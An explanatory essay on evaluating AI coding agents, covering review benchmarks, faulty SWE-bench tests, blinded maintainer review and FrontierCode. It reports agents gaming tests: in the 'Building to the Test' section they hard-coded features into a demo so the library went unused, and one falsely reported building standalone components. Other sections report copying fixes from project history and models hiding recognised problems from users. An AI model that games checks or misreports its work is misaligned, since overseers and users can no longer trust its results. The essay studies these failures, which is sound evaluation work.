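Real mistakes are messier than planted ones, and AI reviewers miss most of them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collects 584 pull requests that each introduced a known bug. The best AI reviewers identified about a third of these bugs, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, identified 8.1 percent. The benchmark separately measures the share of useful comments, since a reviewer can miss the known bug and still make a good point about something else.

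In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how often AI reviewers accept wrong code changes and reject correct ones. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes to Django that agents had written. All 90 passed the benchmark's usual tests, but the researchers judged 55 of them wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers accepted 45 to 78 percent of the wrong changes. Only 27 of the 315 reviews of correct changes ended in rejection, and most of those rejections objected to behaviour that the official fix shares. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, however, the bug report may not have required what the stricter test checks, so some of the faults that reviewers missed are debatable.

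These reviewers raised few false alarms, while Wynter's agents edited nearly every correct change. The difference may come from what the models were asked to do. Shen and colleagues asked for a verdict and told the models to reject a change only if it missed a requirement or had a significant fault. Wynter's agents were told to fix problems, which suggests that problems exist.

Both experiments concern faults that could in principle be demonstrated by running the code. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md are closer to design advice, because no test can show that a sentence in them is unnecessary or out of date. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave three agents the full repositories and the pull requests in which human reviewers had raised 1,962 concerns about such files. The agents raised 1.3 to 3.9 percent of those concerns. In the study's wider set of reviews,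 missing or incorrect content made up 24.6 percent of human reviewers' concerns and 5.4 percent of AI reviewers' concerns. Surface structure made up 2.8 percent of the human reviewers' concerns and 19.0 percent of the AI reviewers'.

The study's title claims too much. Two people reviewing the same document also notice different things, and the study gives no figure for how many of one reviewer's concerns a second would have raised. Many of the pull requests probably changed other files too, since 69 percent of those in the wider collection did, and the review tools may have concentrated on those other files. Still, these problems would have to have had a very large effect on the results for 4 percent to be good.

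### The swap test

A planted flaw shows whether a model notices a particular rule. The swap test asks something broader, whether its advice depends on which codebase it is about:

1. Choose two repositories with the same language, framework, size and purpose, for example booking systems for dentists and for vets.
2. Ask the model for 20 design suggestions about each, in identical words.
3. Replace telling names with descriptions of what the thing does, so that `ToothChart` becomes "the component that records treatment".
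4. Shuffle all 40 suggestions. Ask maintainers who have studied both repositories which one each suggestion belongs to, without telling them how many came from each.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the maintainers match 22 of the 40 suggestions to the right repository. Guessing would give 20 correct matches on average, and 22 or more about 32 percent of the time. If they recognise some share *s* of the suggestions and guess the rest, they should get 40*s* + 20(1 − *s*) right, or 20 + 20*s*. Setting this equal to 22 gives *s* = 0.1, so only about four of the 40 suggestions are recognisably specific to their codebase. With 34 correct matches, the same calculation gives *s* = 0.7, or 28 suggestions.

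Forty suggestions is a small sample. If 22 of the 40 are correct, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 69 percent, and at the upper end nearly two-fifths of the suggestions would be recognisable. Distinguishing mildly specific advice from generic advice requires more suggestions, and preferably more pairs of repositories.

The masking in the third step can remove too little or too much. If it leaves in a giveaway word, the maintainers will match even generic advice to the right repository. For example, "add tests to the code that handles dental insurance" is easy to place, although the advice is only to add tests. The maintainers should therefore write down which fact decided each match, and whether the suggestion would change if that fact were different. If the masking removes too much, even excellent advice becomes unrecognisable. To check for this, the tester can put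 suggestions by the projects' own developers through the same process. If the maintainers can't place those either, a low score for the model isn't evidence that its suggestions are generic.

Advice can also be specific to a codebase and still be bad, so the maintainers should say separately whether they would accept each suggestion in each repository. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they would accept 15 of the 20 suggestions made for the dental system, and 14 of the same 20 for the vets' system. The model is then giving good advice that hardly depends on the code. If they would accept only 4 for the vets' system, the advice would be both good and specific to the dental system's code.

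### Building the suggestion and its rival

Reviewers may simply disagree about which of two designs is better. Agents have made building both of them affordable:

1. Write down the suggestion and the strongest alternative, preferably one that a maintainer favours.
2. Before building either, have someone who doesn't know the suggestion choose a few likely future changes.
3. Have the same agent build both from the same starting point, with the same budget, several times each.
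4. Discard versions that break existing behaviour, then make the chosen changes to the rest and compare the work each one takes.

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a developer who asked an AI assistant to move an application's scoring rules into a separate module. The assistant advised against it as over-engineering, so each screen kept its own copy of the rules. The same afternoon, the developer added a second way of grading. The copies stopped matching, and about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results without any warning. That night the rules were moved into one module. Building both versions and adding the new grading method to each would probably have exposed the problem before it reached the screens. One case isn't evidence about assistants in general, and the advice might have been right if nobody had ever added a second method.

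Using an automatic checker to look for risky changes is a poor substitute for building the suggested designs. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) describes a test of such a checker on 1,455 generated refactorings of single files from 15 Java projects. The checker looked for changes to anything that the rest of the project might rely on. It classed 93.8 percent of the refactorings as high risk, so its warning would rarely help anyone choose between two designs. It found code that would actually break elsewhere in only 7.3 percent. Of the 65 refactorings with conclusive test results, 60 passed, and 50 of those had been classed as high risk. The 65 may not be typical, and passing tests doesn't make a refactoring worthwhile.

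The main danger in building both designs is an unfair comparison. An agent may build a familiar design better than an unfamiliar one. The tester can also pick future changes that favour either design, so somebody else should choose those changes beforehand.

### When the user proposes the bad design

Users often have a design in mind, and a useful adviser has to object when that design is wrong. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested something close to this. For each task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, a model that knew the correct fix wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, pointing to the wrong file, change or cause. The researchers added this suggestion to the task as the user's opinion, in the form "I think the issue is in...", and the agent was free to ignore it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

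| Model | Verified | Verified, bad advice | Pro | Pro, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 57.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 | 70.8 | 53.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 | 68.8 | 53.8 | 37.2 |

Agents that went along with the user did so mostly because they accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it. On SWE-bench Verified, a general warning about misleading suggestions reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's relative loss only from 10.5 to 9.3 percent. In simulated customer service conversations, the Gemini models recognised the problem in their written reasoning but did not tell the user in 23 to 34 percent of such cases.

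These were wrong diagnoses of bugs, which an agent can discover by running the tests. Even when told to follow the bad suggestion, agents still solved 50 to 61 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Code with a bad module boundary passes the tests, so running them won't show an agent that it accepted a bad design. Agents may well agree with bad designs more often than these figures suggest.

A tester can check this directly by having a user make the same suggestion, with equal confidence, in an original and an altered repository: "I think we should wrap the model in DDP." The agent should object in nanochat, which has its own routine for that job, and agree in a copy changed to rely on DDP. The altered copy is needed because an agent that objects to everything would pass on the original alone. Objections can also be wrong, as when the assistant talked its user out of the scoring module. The tester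 should also ask whether to use DDP without stating an opinion, to see what the agent recommends without pressure from the user.

### Fluent advice and ordinary advice

Maintainers can also be too agreeable. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that novices did worse on an open-ended problem with a highly agreeable chatbot. The chatbot could mislead them by echoing their existing idea of the task, which was hard to notice. Maintainers know far more than novices, but a confident paragraph about "separation of concerns" also repeats what most of them already believe. They may approve it without asking which concerns the code fails to separate.

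Good prose gives a suggestion less of an advantage if every suggestion follows the same short form: the problem, the place in the code that shows it, the proposed change and its drawbacks. To check for any remaining advantage, a tester can mix in decoys, which are suggestions that the model wrote without seeing the repository. If maintainers approve the decoys as often as the other suggestions, either they are responding to the style or the generic advice is good. Shen and colleagues also used decoys to test whether their 27 false alarms had any merit. They mixed them with 27 rejections of changes that really were wrong, to hide which were which from the models grading them.

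Common advice is often good. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) examined 51,412 refactorings from agents' work on open-source Java projects. The two most frequent kinds were renaming a variable and changing its type, and the refactorings overall brought small but statistically significant improvements in structure. Moving duplicated scoring rules into one module is also standard textbook advice, and it was right for that application. A maintainer who marks such a suggestion down for being ordinary is rewarding novelty, which a model could exploit by proposing something strange. The suggestion should get full marks for correctness, but it should get no marks for specificity unless the model can point to copies of the rules that have already begun to differ.

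## Tests as graders, and how they misjudge a change

Most benchmarks judge an agent's change by running hidden tests on it. OpenAI describes the usual arrangement in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. Some tests fail on the original code and must pass after the change, to show that the agent fixed the problem. Others, called regression tests, pass on the original code and must keep passing, to show that the agent didn't break anything else. The change counts as correct only if it passes every test.

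For the bank program that should reject records dated in the future, a test of the first kind would import a file containing a future date and check that the final report shows an error. A regression test would import an ordinary file and check that the result is the same as before.

Tests can accept a wrong change. For example, if no test imports a file with good records after a bad one, the tests will still pass when a change makes the import stop at the first error. Tests can also reject a correct change, for example because they check for the message "date is in the future" and the agent wrote "future date not allowed". Benchmarks made from real projects are prone to both errors because the projects' developers wrote the tests to check a solution they already had, not to judge other solutions to the same problem.

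### Right changes that fail

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent of these tasks.

In 35.5 percent of these tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't give. In one task from pylint, a code checker, a user wants a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so an agent that writes the same function under another name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't mention. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but its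 tests also cover two others that the same pull request fixed.

The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks a strong model struggled with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the full 500. Choosing tasks this way helps find tests that reject right answers, but it is a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones, because agents seldom fail a task whose tests are too lenient.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

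In early July 2026, OpenAI also published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as the replacement. An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 that looked faulty. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed. In the first, agents based on Codex ran the tests, inspected the repository and studied how models had failed, repeating this several times per task before a researcher made the final decision. This review counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers formed a view of each task before seeing the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's own estimate is about 30 percent.

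The faults were mainly of four kinds. Some tests were too strict and enforced details that the prompt didn't specify. Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer. Some tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. Some prompts pointed to the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests. The two reviews differed most on low coverage. The engineers gave it as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1 percent.

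Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the real share could be higher. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable. That range is lower, but it includes only ambiguous tasks and overly narrow tests, not lenient ones.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

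### At least ten points from broken tasks

The best score on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model could score at most 70 percent from sound tasks alone. At least 10.3 points of the best score, or about 75 tasks, must then come from broken ones. This minimum is 7.7 points with the lower count of broken tasks from the two reviews and 14.4 with the upper count. If 30 percent are broken and the model solved only 90 percent of the sound tasks, those would contribute 63 points. The other 17.3 would come from broken tasks, so the model would have passed more than half of them.

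Low coverage is the easiest explanation, since half a solution may be enough to pass, but it can't account for everything. By the engineers' figures, low coverage is the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks, so at least 5 of the 14.4 points come from tasks with a different main fault. By the agent-assisted review's figures, at least 3.6 of the 7.7 points do. Those other faults should have made it harder for the model to pass, but it could still do so by guessing a conventional name such as `get_annotation`, or by remembering or looking up the original solution.

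According to Hyrax (2026), researchers at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63 percent of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. When they sealed the history and restricted internet access, its score fell only from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, so it could evidently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Even 73.0 percent is more than a model could score by solving only the sound tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the history.

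Broken tasks can account for at most 30 of the 57 points gained, so at least 27 came from sound tasks, though agents may have looked up some of those fixes too.

### Wrong changes that pass

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for the opposite error. They took 11,041 changes that the 30 leading agents had made on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the official tests, and produced stricter tests:

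1. A language model reads the issue, the gold patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests for unusual cases.
2. It loosens any new test that depends on the gold patch's particular choices, such as the exact wording of an error message.
3. A program traces which lines of code the gold patch affects, and the model writes tests for any that no test has run yet.
4. The model writes subtly wrong versions of the gold patch that still pass, and then writes tests that catch them.

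The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the changes, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place. In one Django task, the code had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original tests tried only text passwords, so they accepted 25 changes that would fail on a password stored as a number.

If the stricter tests are right, the top agent failed 37.8 percent of the tasks, and the original tests passed it on 44 percent of those failures, or 16.6 percent of all tasks. The second-place agent fell from 77.4 to 65.4 percent under the stricter tests, so the original tests passed it on 35 percent of its failures. Weak tests can therefore inflate some agents' scores more than others'. Here they inflated the top agent's score by enough to put it ahead of the second-place agent, which scored higher on the stricter tests.

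Stricter tests can also reject correct changes. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 where the new tests were still too closely tied to the gold patch, and corrected those tests. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2 percent. Some of the remaining rejections are debatable, as Shen and colleagues found with their own stricter tests. A maintainer might not care about numeric passwords, for example.

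An earlier study, *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, found that 29.6 percent of changes that passed the tests behaved differently from the gold patch. Manual inspection showed that only 28.6 percent of these were certainly wrong, which gives a more cautious estimate of about 8.5 percent of all passing changes. The two studies cover different sets of agents, but 8 to 20 percent seems a fair guess for the share of passing changes that are wrong.

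Harder tasks don't have better tests. In their conference slides, Yu and colleagues report that the stricter tests caught at least one wrongly accepted change in 97 of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks (64.7 percent), compared with 50.2 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified. Their sampling slightly inflates the Pro figure, because they included only tasks that at least one agent had passed. On SWE-bench Verified, the first batch of extra tests found most of the affected tasks, exposing faulty changes in 190. Tracing the affected lines raised the count to 198, and the deliberately wrong versions raised it to 251. A tester can therefore gain a lot just by asking a model for more tests and checking them by hand.

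### Full marks for an unused library

An agent can also pass sound tests without delivering what the user asked for. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a Microsoft study from June, asked agents to rebuild a data table from the React web framework in Angular, another framework, as a library that other programs could reuse. The agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. A library does nothing visible by itself, so the tests ran on a demo application that should have used it.

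In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and built real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. In the other 12, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't read the test code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In seven of the eleven, however, at least one major feature, such as sorting or selecting rows, worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demo. The library's version was unused or didn't exist. One agent wrote a single 1,758-line file with no library, then reported that it had built standalone components.

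Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the library's code for a feature with code that does nothing, then running the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the result had not depended on the library. In a Claude run with the same original score, 12 of the 29 failed.

GPT-5.5 wrote features directly into the demo, bypassing the library, in five of its six runs with access to the tests, including two in which the instructions warned that the tests were an aid and not the goal. Claude did so in two of six, both without the warning. The tests could have caught the problem if the researchers had also run them on a second demo that they wrote themselves using only the library. The experiment covered one task and two models, so it is weak evidence of how often agents do this elsewhere. The agents could also run the tests, which is impossible when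 tests are hidden but usual in everyday programming.

### Checking design rules by program

The demo scored full marks because the tests checked only behaviour. A program can also check some simple rules about structure. A file normally has to import another before it can use it, so a checker can read every import line, work out which modules depend on which, and compare the result with a list of allowed dependencies. In a three-layer web application, for example, the pages may use the business rules, which may use the database code, but the pages may not use the database code directly. A change that imports the database code into a page fails the check, even if the page works.

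*ContextCov* (2026) turns rules from instruction files into checks of this kind. For example, Microsoft's editor VS Code keeps general utilities in a base layer. An agent might put a function that tidies file paths in a higher layer, next to the code that calls it, and the checker would immediately report that the function is in the wrong layer. Other rules concern what a module is responsible for, and checking these takes judgement.

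Parnas's program shows how an agent could satisfy a check and still defeat its purpose. A checker can forbid every other module to import the packed text from line storage. But an agent could add a function to line storage that returns the packed text unchanged, and have the letter counter call it. The code would pass the check, but a change to the packing would still break the letter counts.

Like tests, rule checks can reject good changes and accept bad ones. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026), which uses such checks to guide automatic repairs, warns that an incomplete or incorrect list of rules can reject an appropriate change. Checkers also miss some dependencies. Ghimire and Damian cite a comparison in which ten checkers detected an average of 77 percent of the dependencies in test code.

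### How often working changes break the rules

*SWE-Gate* (2026) gives each task one test for the bug and another for a design rule. It also includes two reference solutions. One fixes the bug but breaks the rule, which shows that the bug test doesn't already enforce the rule. The other satisfies both, which shows that an agent could do the same. Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Gate* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, reports that 221 of the 644 changes that fixed the bug broke the rule, or 34.3 percent. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug in 74.9 percent of tasks, but fixed it and followed the rule in only 52.8 percent.

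Vaughan also reports that the older GPT-4o-mini fixed only 9.2 percent of the bugs and kept the rule in 46.4 percent of cases. The second figure is almost certainly the share among only the changes that fixed the bug, because for all four models, multiplying the two rates gives exactly the rate of doing both. Vaughan therefore seems to misread the figure in concluding that the model is better at following conventions than at fixing bugs.

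In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service repeatedly, first without structural requirements and then with added requirements for a layered architecture, a particular database, and a standard library for accessing it. Tests checked the behaviour, and a run scored zero if an automatic check found that it had broken a requirement. For the eight combinations of model and harness that did well without the requirements, the average score fell by 30 points when they were added. Ghimire and Damian cite the study as finding an average drop of 27 points in the share of tests passed, but both the paper and the abstract presented at a conference in October give 30.

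Nearly all of the drop came from programs that didn't work properly, rather than from agents ignoring the architecture, because it was still 28 points without the penalty for broken requirements. Requiring the database PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points, and requiring the layered architecture lowered them by 9.1. Using a real database is extra work as well as a constraint, and human programmers would presumably make more mistakes with one too. The results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. With all the requirements in force, the best combination passed 78.6 percent of the individual checks, but only 8.3 percent of its runs passed every one.

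*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* grades changes by rules closer to those of real projects. Its benchmark links 495 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro to 1,787 design constraints taken from code reviews, and three language models vote on whether a change follows them. On the Verified tasks, three agents passed the tests 70 to 77 percent of the time, but 36 to 43 percent of their changes broke at least one applicable constraint. Passing the tests barely predicted whether a change followed the constraints.

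In one case, Django returned duplicate results from a database. An early patch removed them with `distinct()` and passed the tests, but it didn't work properly on PostgreSQL, so the developers reverted it. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until they settled on a different approach. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro proposed `distinct()` again and passed all the benchmark's tests. A test on PostgreSQL could have caught the problem, so this is arguably an ordinary bug that lacked a test, as are some other "design" failures.

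The link between tests and design looks weak partly because of mistakes in judging, which make any real link look weaker. The models' votes agreed with human experts in 80.8 percent of a sample. Some gold patches also break the constraints, and without knowing how many, a reader can't tell how much worse the agents are than the projects' own developers. Not knowing the constraints explains only part of the agents' violations. When the researchers supplied the relevant constraints and asked for a revision, Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate on the Pro tasks fell only from 37.2 to 30.8 percent, and most of the models passed fewer tests than before.

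### Testing the tests first

A tester can find many of these faults before they affect a result:

1. Run the tests on the original code, where the tests for the new behaviour should fail, and on the maintainers' solution, which should pass everything.
2. Ask a programmer who hasn't seen that solution to do the task from the description alone. If the tests reject work that a maintainer would accept, loosen them or add the missing requirement to the description.
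3. Write one plausible solution that is wrong, and another that works but breaks the design rule. If the tests accept either, add a test or a rule check.
4. When an agent submits its change, disable the part that the user asked for and run the tests again. If they still pass, some other code is doing the work.

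## Review by maintainers and by written criteria

Even good tests can't show whether a maintainer would want a change. The share of an agent's pull requests that real projects merge is an imperfect measure of this, because merge decisions depend on much besides the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found clear failures by the agent in only 35.7 percent. Another 31.2 percent were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1 percent for no visible reason. Of 364 merged pull requests, 15.4 percent had needed a reviewer's feedback or extra commits first.

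Reviewers also judge code differently when they think an AI wrote it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes maintainers who rejected changes on principle, or only because they looked AI-generated. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners whether, without asking for more explanation, they would accept various changes that had passed the automatic checks. For a refactoring described as leaving behaviour unchanged, 52.3 percent were likely to accept a person's version and 19.7 percent an AI's. The label alone probably accounts for only part of this gap, because the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently. Even so, reviewers need to be kept from knowing who wrote the code if they are to judge the code itself.

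### METR's blinded review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study of this kind in March 2026. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 gold patches from 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

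1. METR collected existing attempts by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and removed leftover debugging files.
2. It uploaded each change to a private copy of the repository as it stood when the issue was open.
3. The maintainers reviewed the changes in rounds, with no issue appearing twice in a round. They knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones.
4. For each change, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to something they would merge.
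5. In the main analysis, METR counted every change that failed the hidden tests as rejected.

The last step could be unfair to agents because tests often reject correct work. METR therefore had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. Other parts of the design favoured the agents. For example, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask for.

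Even when the author is hidden, a maintainer may remember a gold patch that their own project merged, or recognise an AI's style. Seeing the same issue several times could also have made the maintainers stricter or more lenient, but METR found no sign that acceptance depended on the round.

Maintainers rejected some changes that had passed the tests because they didn't properly solve the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality. GPT-5 had more trouble with quality than Anthropic's models did. METR's "code quality" category covers both verbose code, which is bad in any project, and code that ignores the repository's own standards. We therefore can't tell from the study how many rejections came from an agent following common patterns instead of the project's own.

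### The golden baseline

Maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 gold patches (68 percent), although the project had already merged all of them. METR calls this rate the golden baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 / 0.68 = 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the average share of the models' attempts that passed the tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than the share maintainers accepted. Without it, the gap is 34.9 points. Dividing the maintainers' raw acceptance rate by 0.68 raises it by 47 percent, and this increase accounts for the 10.7-point difference between the two gaps, so the raw rate must have been about 23 percent. The adjusted rate is then about 33 percent, and the pass rate under the tests about 58 percent. By these figures, maintainers would reject roughly 42 percent of the changes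 that passed the tests, even after the adjustment. METR rounds this to "roughly half".

The raw gap overstates how much worse the agents' changes are, because it includes rejections that human work also receives. But the adjusted figure depends on the assumption that reviewers sometimes reject good changes and never accept bad ones. If they accepted 10 percent of bad changes, a raw rate of 34 percent would mean that (34 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 41 percent, of the model's changes were good, instead of 50 percent.

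The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 80 percent, so dividing the raw 34 percent by the baseline could give anything from 43 to 63 percent. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. A tester who plans to divide by a golden baseline should collect more gold patches than METR did.

METR's study shows fairly convincingly that the tested models' scores on SWE-bench Verified overstated how much of their work a maintainer would merge as submitted. Its evidence on whether the gap is widening is weak. METR doesn't claim to have found something that agents can't learn to do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change after review, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The study also used old issues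 and models from 2025 or earlier, and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

### Turning a maintainer's judgement into criteria

Maintainers have to repeat a blinded review for each new model, but they only have to write criteria once, because other people or programs can apply them to every later change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate attempt at this so far, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Its first version had 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories, and the maintainers who wrote the tasks spent more than 40 hours on each.

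1. A maintainer chooses a task from their own repository and describes it briefly, as they might to a human contributor. The agent also gets the project's general rules on testing and style.
2. The maintainer lists the criteria for a good change. Each is either a blocking criterion, which the change must meet before they would merge it, or a non-blocking one, such as readability. They also give the criteria weights.
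3. They choose a way to check each criterion. Hidden tests check behaviour, commands check that the code builds and follows the formatting rules, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.
4. They try to cheat their own criteria with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. They also write a valid solution that differs from the reference, to find criteria that are too rigid. Devin looks for further ways to cheat.
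5. They write four more solutions meant to score at different levels between 0 and 100 percent, to check that the criteria separate better work from worse.
6. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the task and can send it back.

A change that misses any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Two of the checks cover things that ordinary hidden tests don't. One limits which files the agent may edit or how many lines it may change. The other runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail, because a test that already passes there can't show that the agent fixed anything.

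The second check is easy to satisfy by accident. If the task is to add a function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, even if it checks nothing useful. *SWE Atlas* uses a stricter version when the agent writes tests for existing code. The tests must pass on the working code and fail after the researchers replace the relevant part with code that does nothing. A tester could apply both checks to the same change.

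FrontierCode also lets a language model adjust the hidden tests, or the program itself, to fit the names an agent chose. This keeps good work from failing over a function name, but the model might also repair a real fault. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81 percent less often than SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere in their post, the 81 percent refers to all grading errors, including rejections of correct solutions. Either would be a large improvement, but outsiders can't check the figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private.

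### Two ways to print a warning

The task that Cognition has published comes from `jsonschema`, a C++ project. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. It must then use the function for every warning in the program. Some warnings are several lines long. In simplified form, the maintainer wants this:

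```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may stop working.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr     << "Other files may stop working.\n";
```

Both versions print the same two lines to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`, so no test of the output can distinguish them. But the second version works only as long as `LOG_WARNING()` also writes to standard error. If somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, the first version sends the whole message there, while the second puts "This removes identifiers" in the file and leaves the other line on the screen. The function was meant to keep the destination of warnings in one place, and Opus 4.8 had copied that decision into every long warning. Parnas's line storage module fails in the same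 way if another module reads the packed text directly.

The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so Opus 4.8's change scored zero. That is harsh for a mistake that one review comment would fix, but FrontierCode measures the first attempt, as METR did. The mistake is also little evidence of whether Opus 4.8 understood `jsonschema`, because a programmer could spot it from the task description and those two lines, without reading the rest of the repository. It is a failure of general design judgement, and a model could learn to avoid it in every codebase without getting any better at following a project's own rules.

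### FrontierCode 2.0 and thoroughness

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, uses 55 percent more repositories and 43 percent more blocking criteria than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 89 percent more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra second with 42.8 percent. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon were well behind, with 28.6 and 26.3 percent.

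The overall score is the share of attempts that clear every blocking criterion, multiplied by the average score of those attempts, so it isn't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent overall, so it must have cleared the blocking criteria in at least that share of its attempts. As a hypothetical example, if those attempts earned 80 percent of the available points on average, it cleared the blocking criteria in 57 percent of its attempts.

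The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. This comes closer to testing knowledge of the codebase than the `LOG_WARNING()` example does, because the agent has to discover that the second part exists.

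Thoroughness is hard to grade fairly, though. OpenAI faulted SWE-bench Verified for including tests of bugs that the task description didn't mention, and FrontierCode's scope limits penalise agents for changing more than they need to. Whether fixing the second bug is thorough or excessive depends on what a competent contributor would infer, and the maintainer who wrote the task already knows the answer. As with hidden tests, having a programmer who hasn't seen the criteria try the task would help settle this.

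Criteria written without time pressure can also be stricter than a project's own review. In 80 percent of the 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because closer inspection found unusual cases that the merged change missed. Correcting the reference for those cases is reasonable, but it makes a golden baseline more necessary. If the originally merged changes scored only 60 percent under the same criteria, a score of 45.5 would be much closer to what the project accepted. Lu and colleagues gave no such baseline for the first version.

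Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells an agent that competes with some of those it tests, and it benefits if people believe that coding is far from solved. Because the tasks are private, readers have to trust the company's account of its grading. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks AI models, now bases 15 percent of its main index on FrontierCode 2.0. That makes the benchmark more influential but doesn't verify its criteria.

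### Whole features in company code

In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, tested agents on 43 features for mature company repositories. Open-source issues are usually small, but the median reference solution here changed 1,465 lines in 15 files. Each agent received a product requirement document, which sets out what the feature must do and which business rules it must follow.

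The criteria came from two automated passes. One extracted requirements from the document without access to the code, and the other listed the changes in the accepted solution without inferring their purpose. The researchers' system then compared the two lists to remove incidental edits. People who knew the business checked the rest and revised or removed 56 criteria, leaving 750. A feature earns full, half or no credit on each criterion, and it counts as complete if it scores at least 95 out of 100 and earns at least half credit on every criterion.

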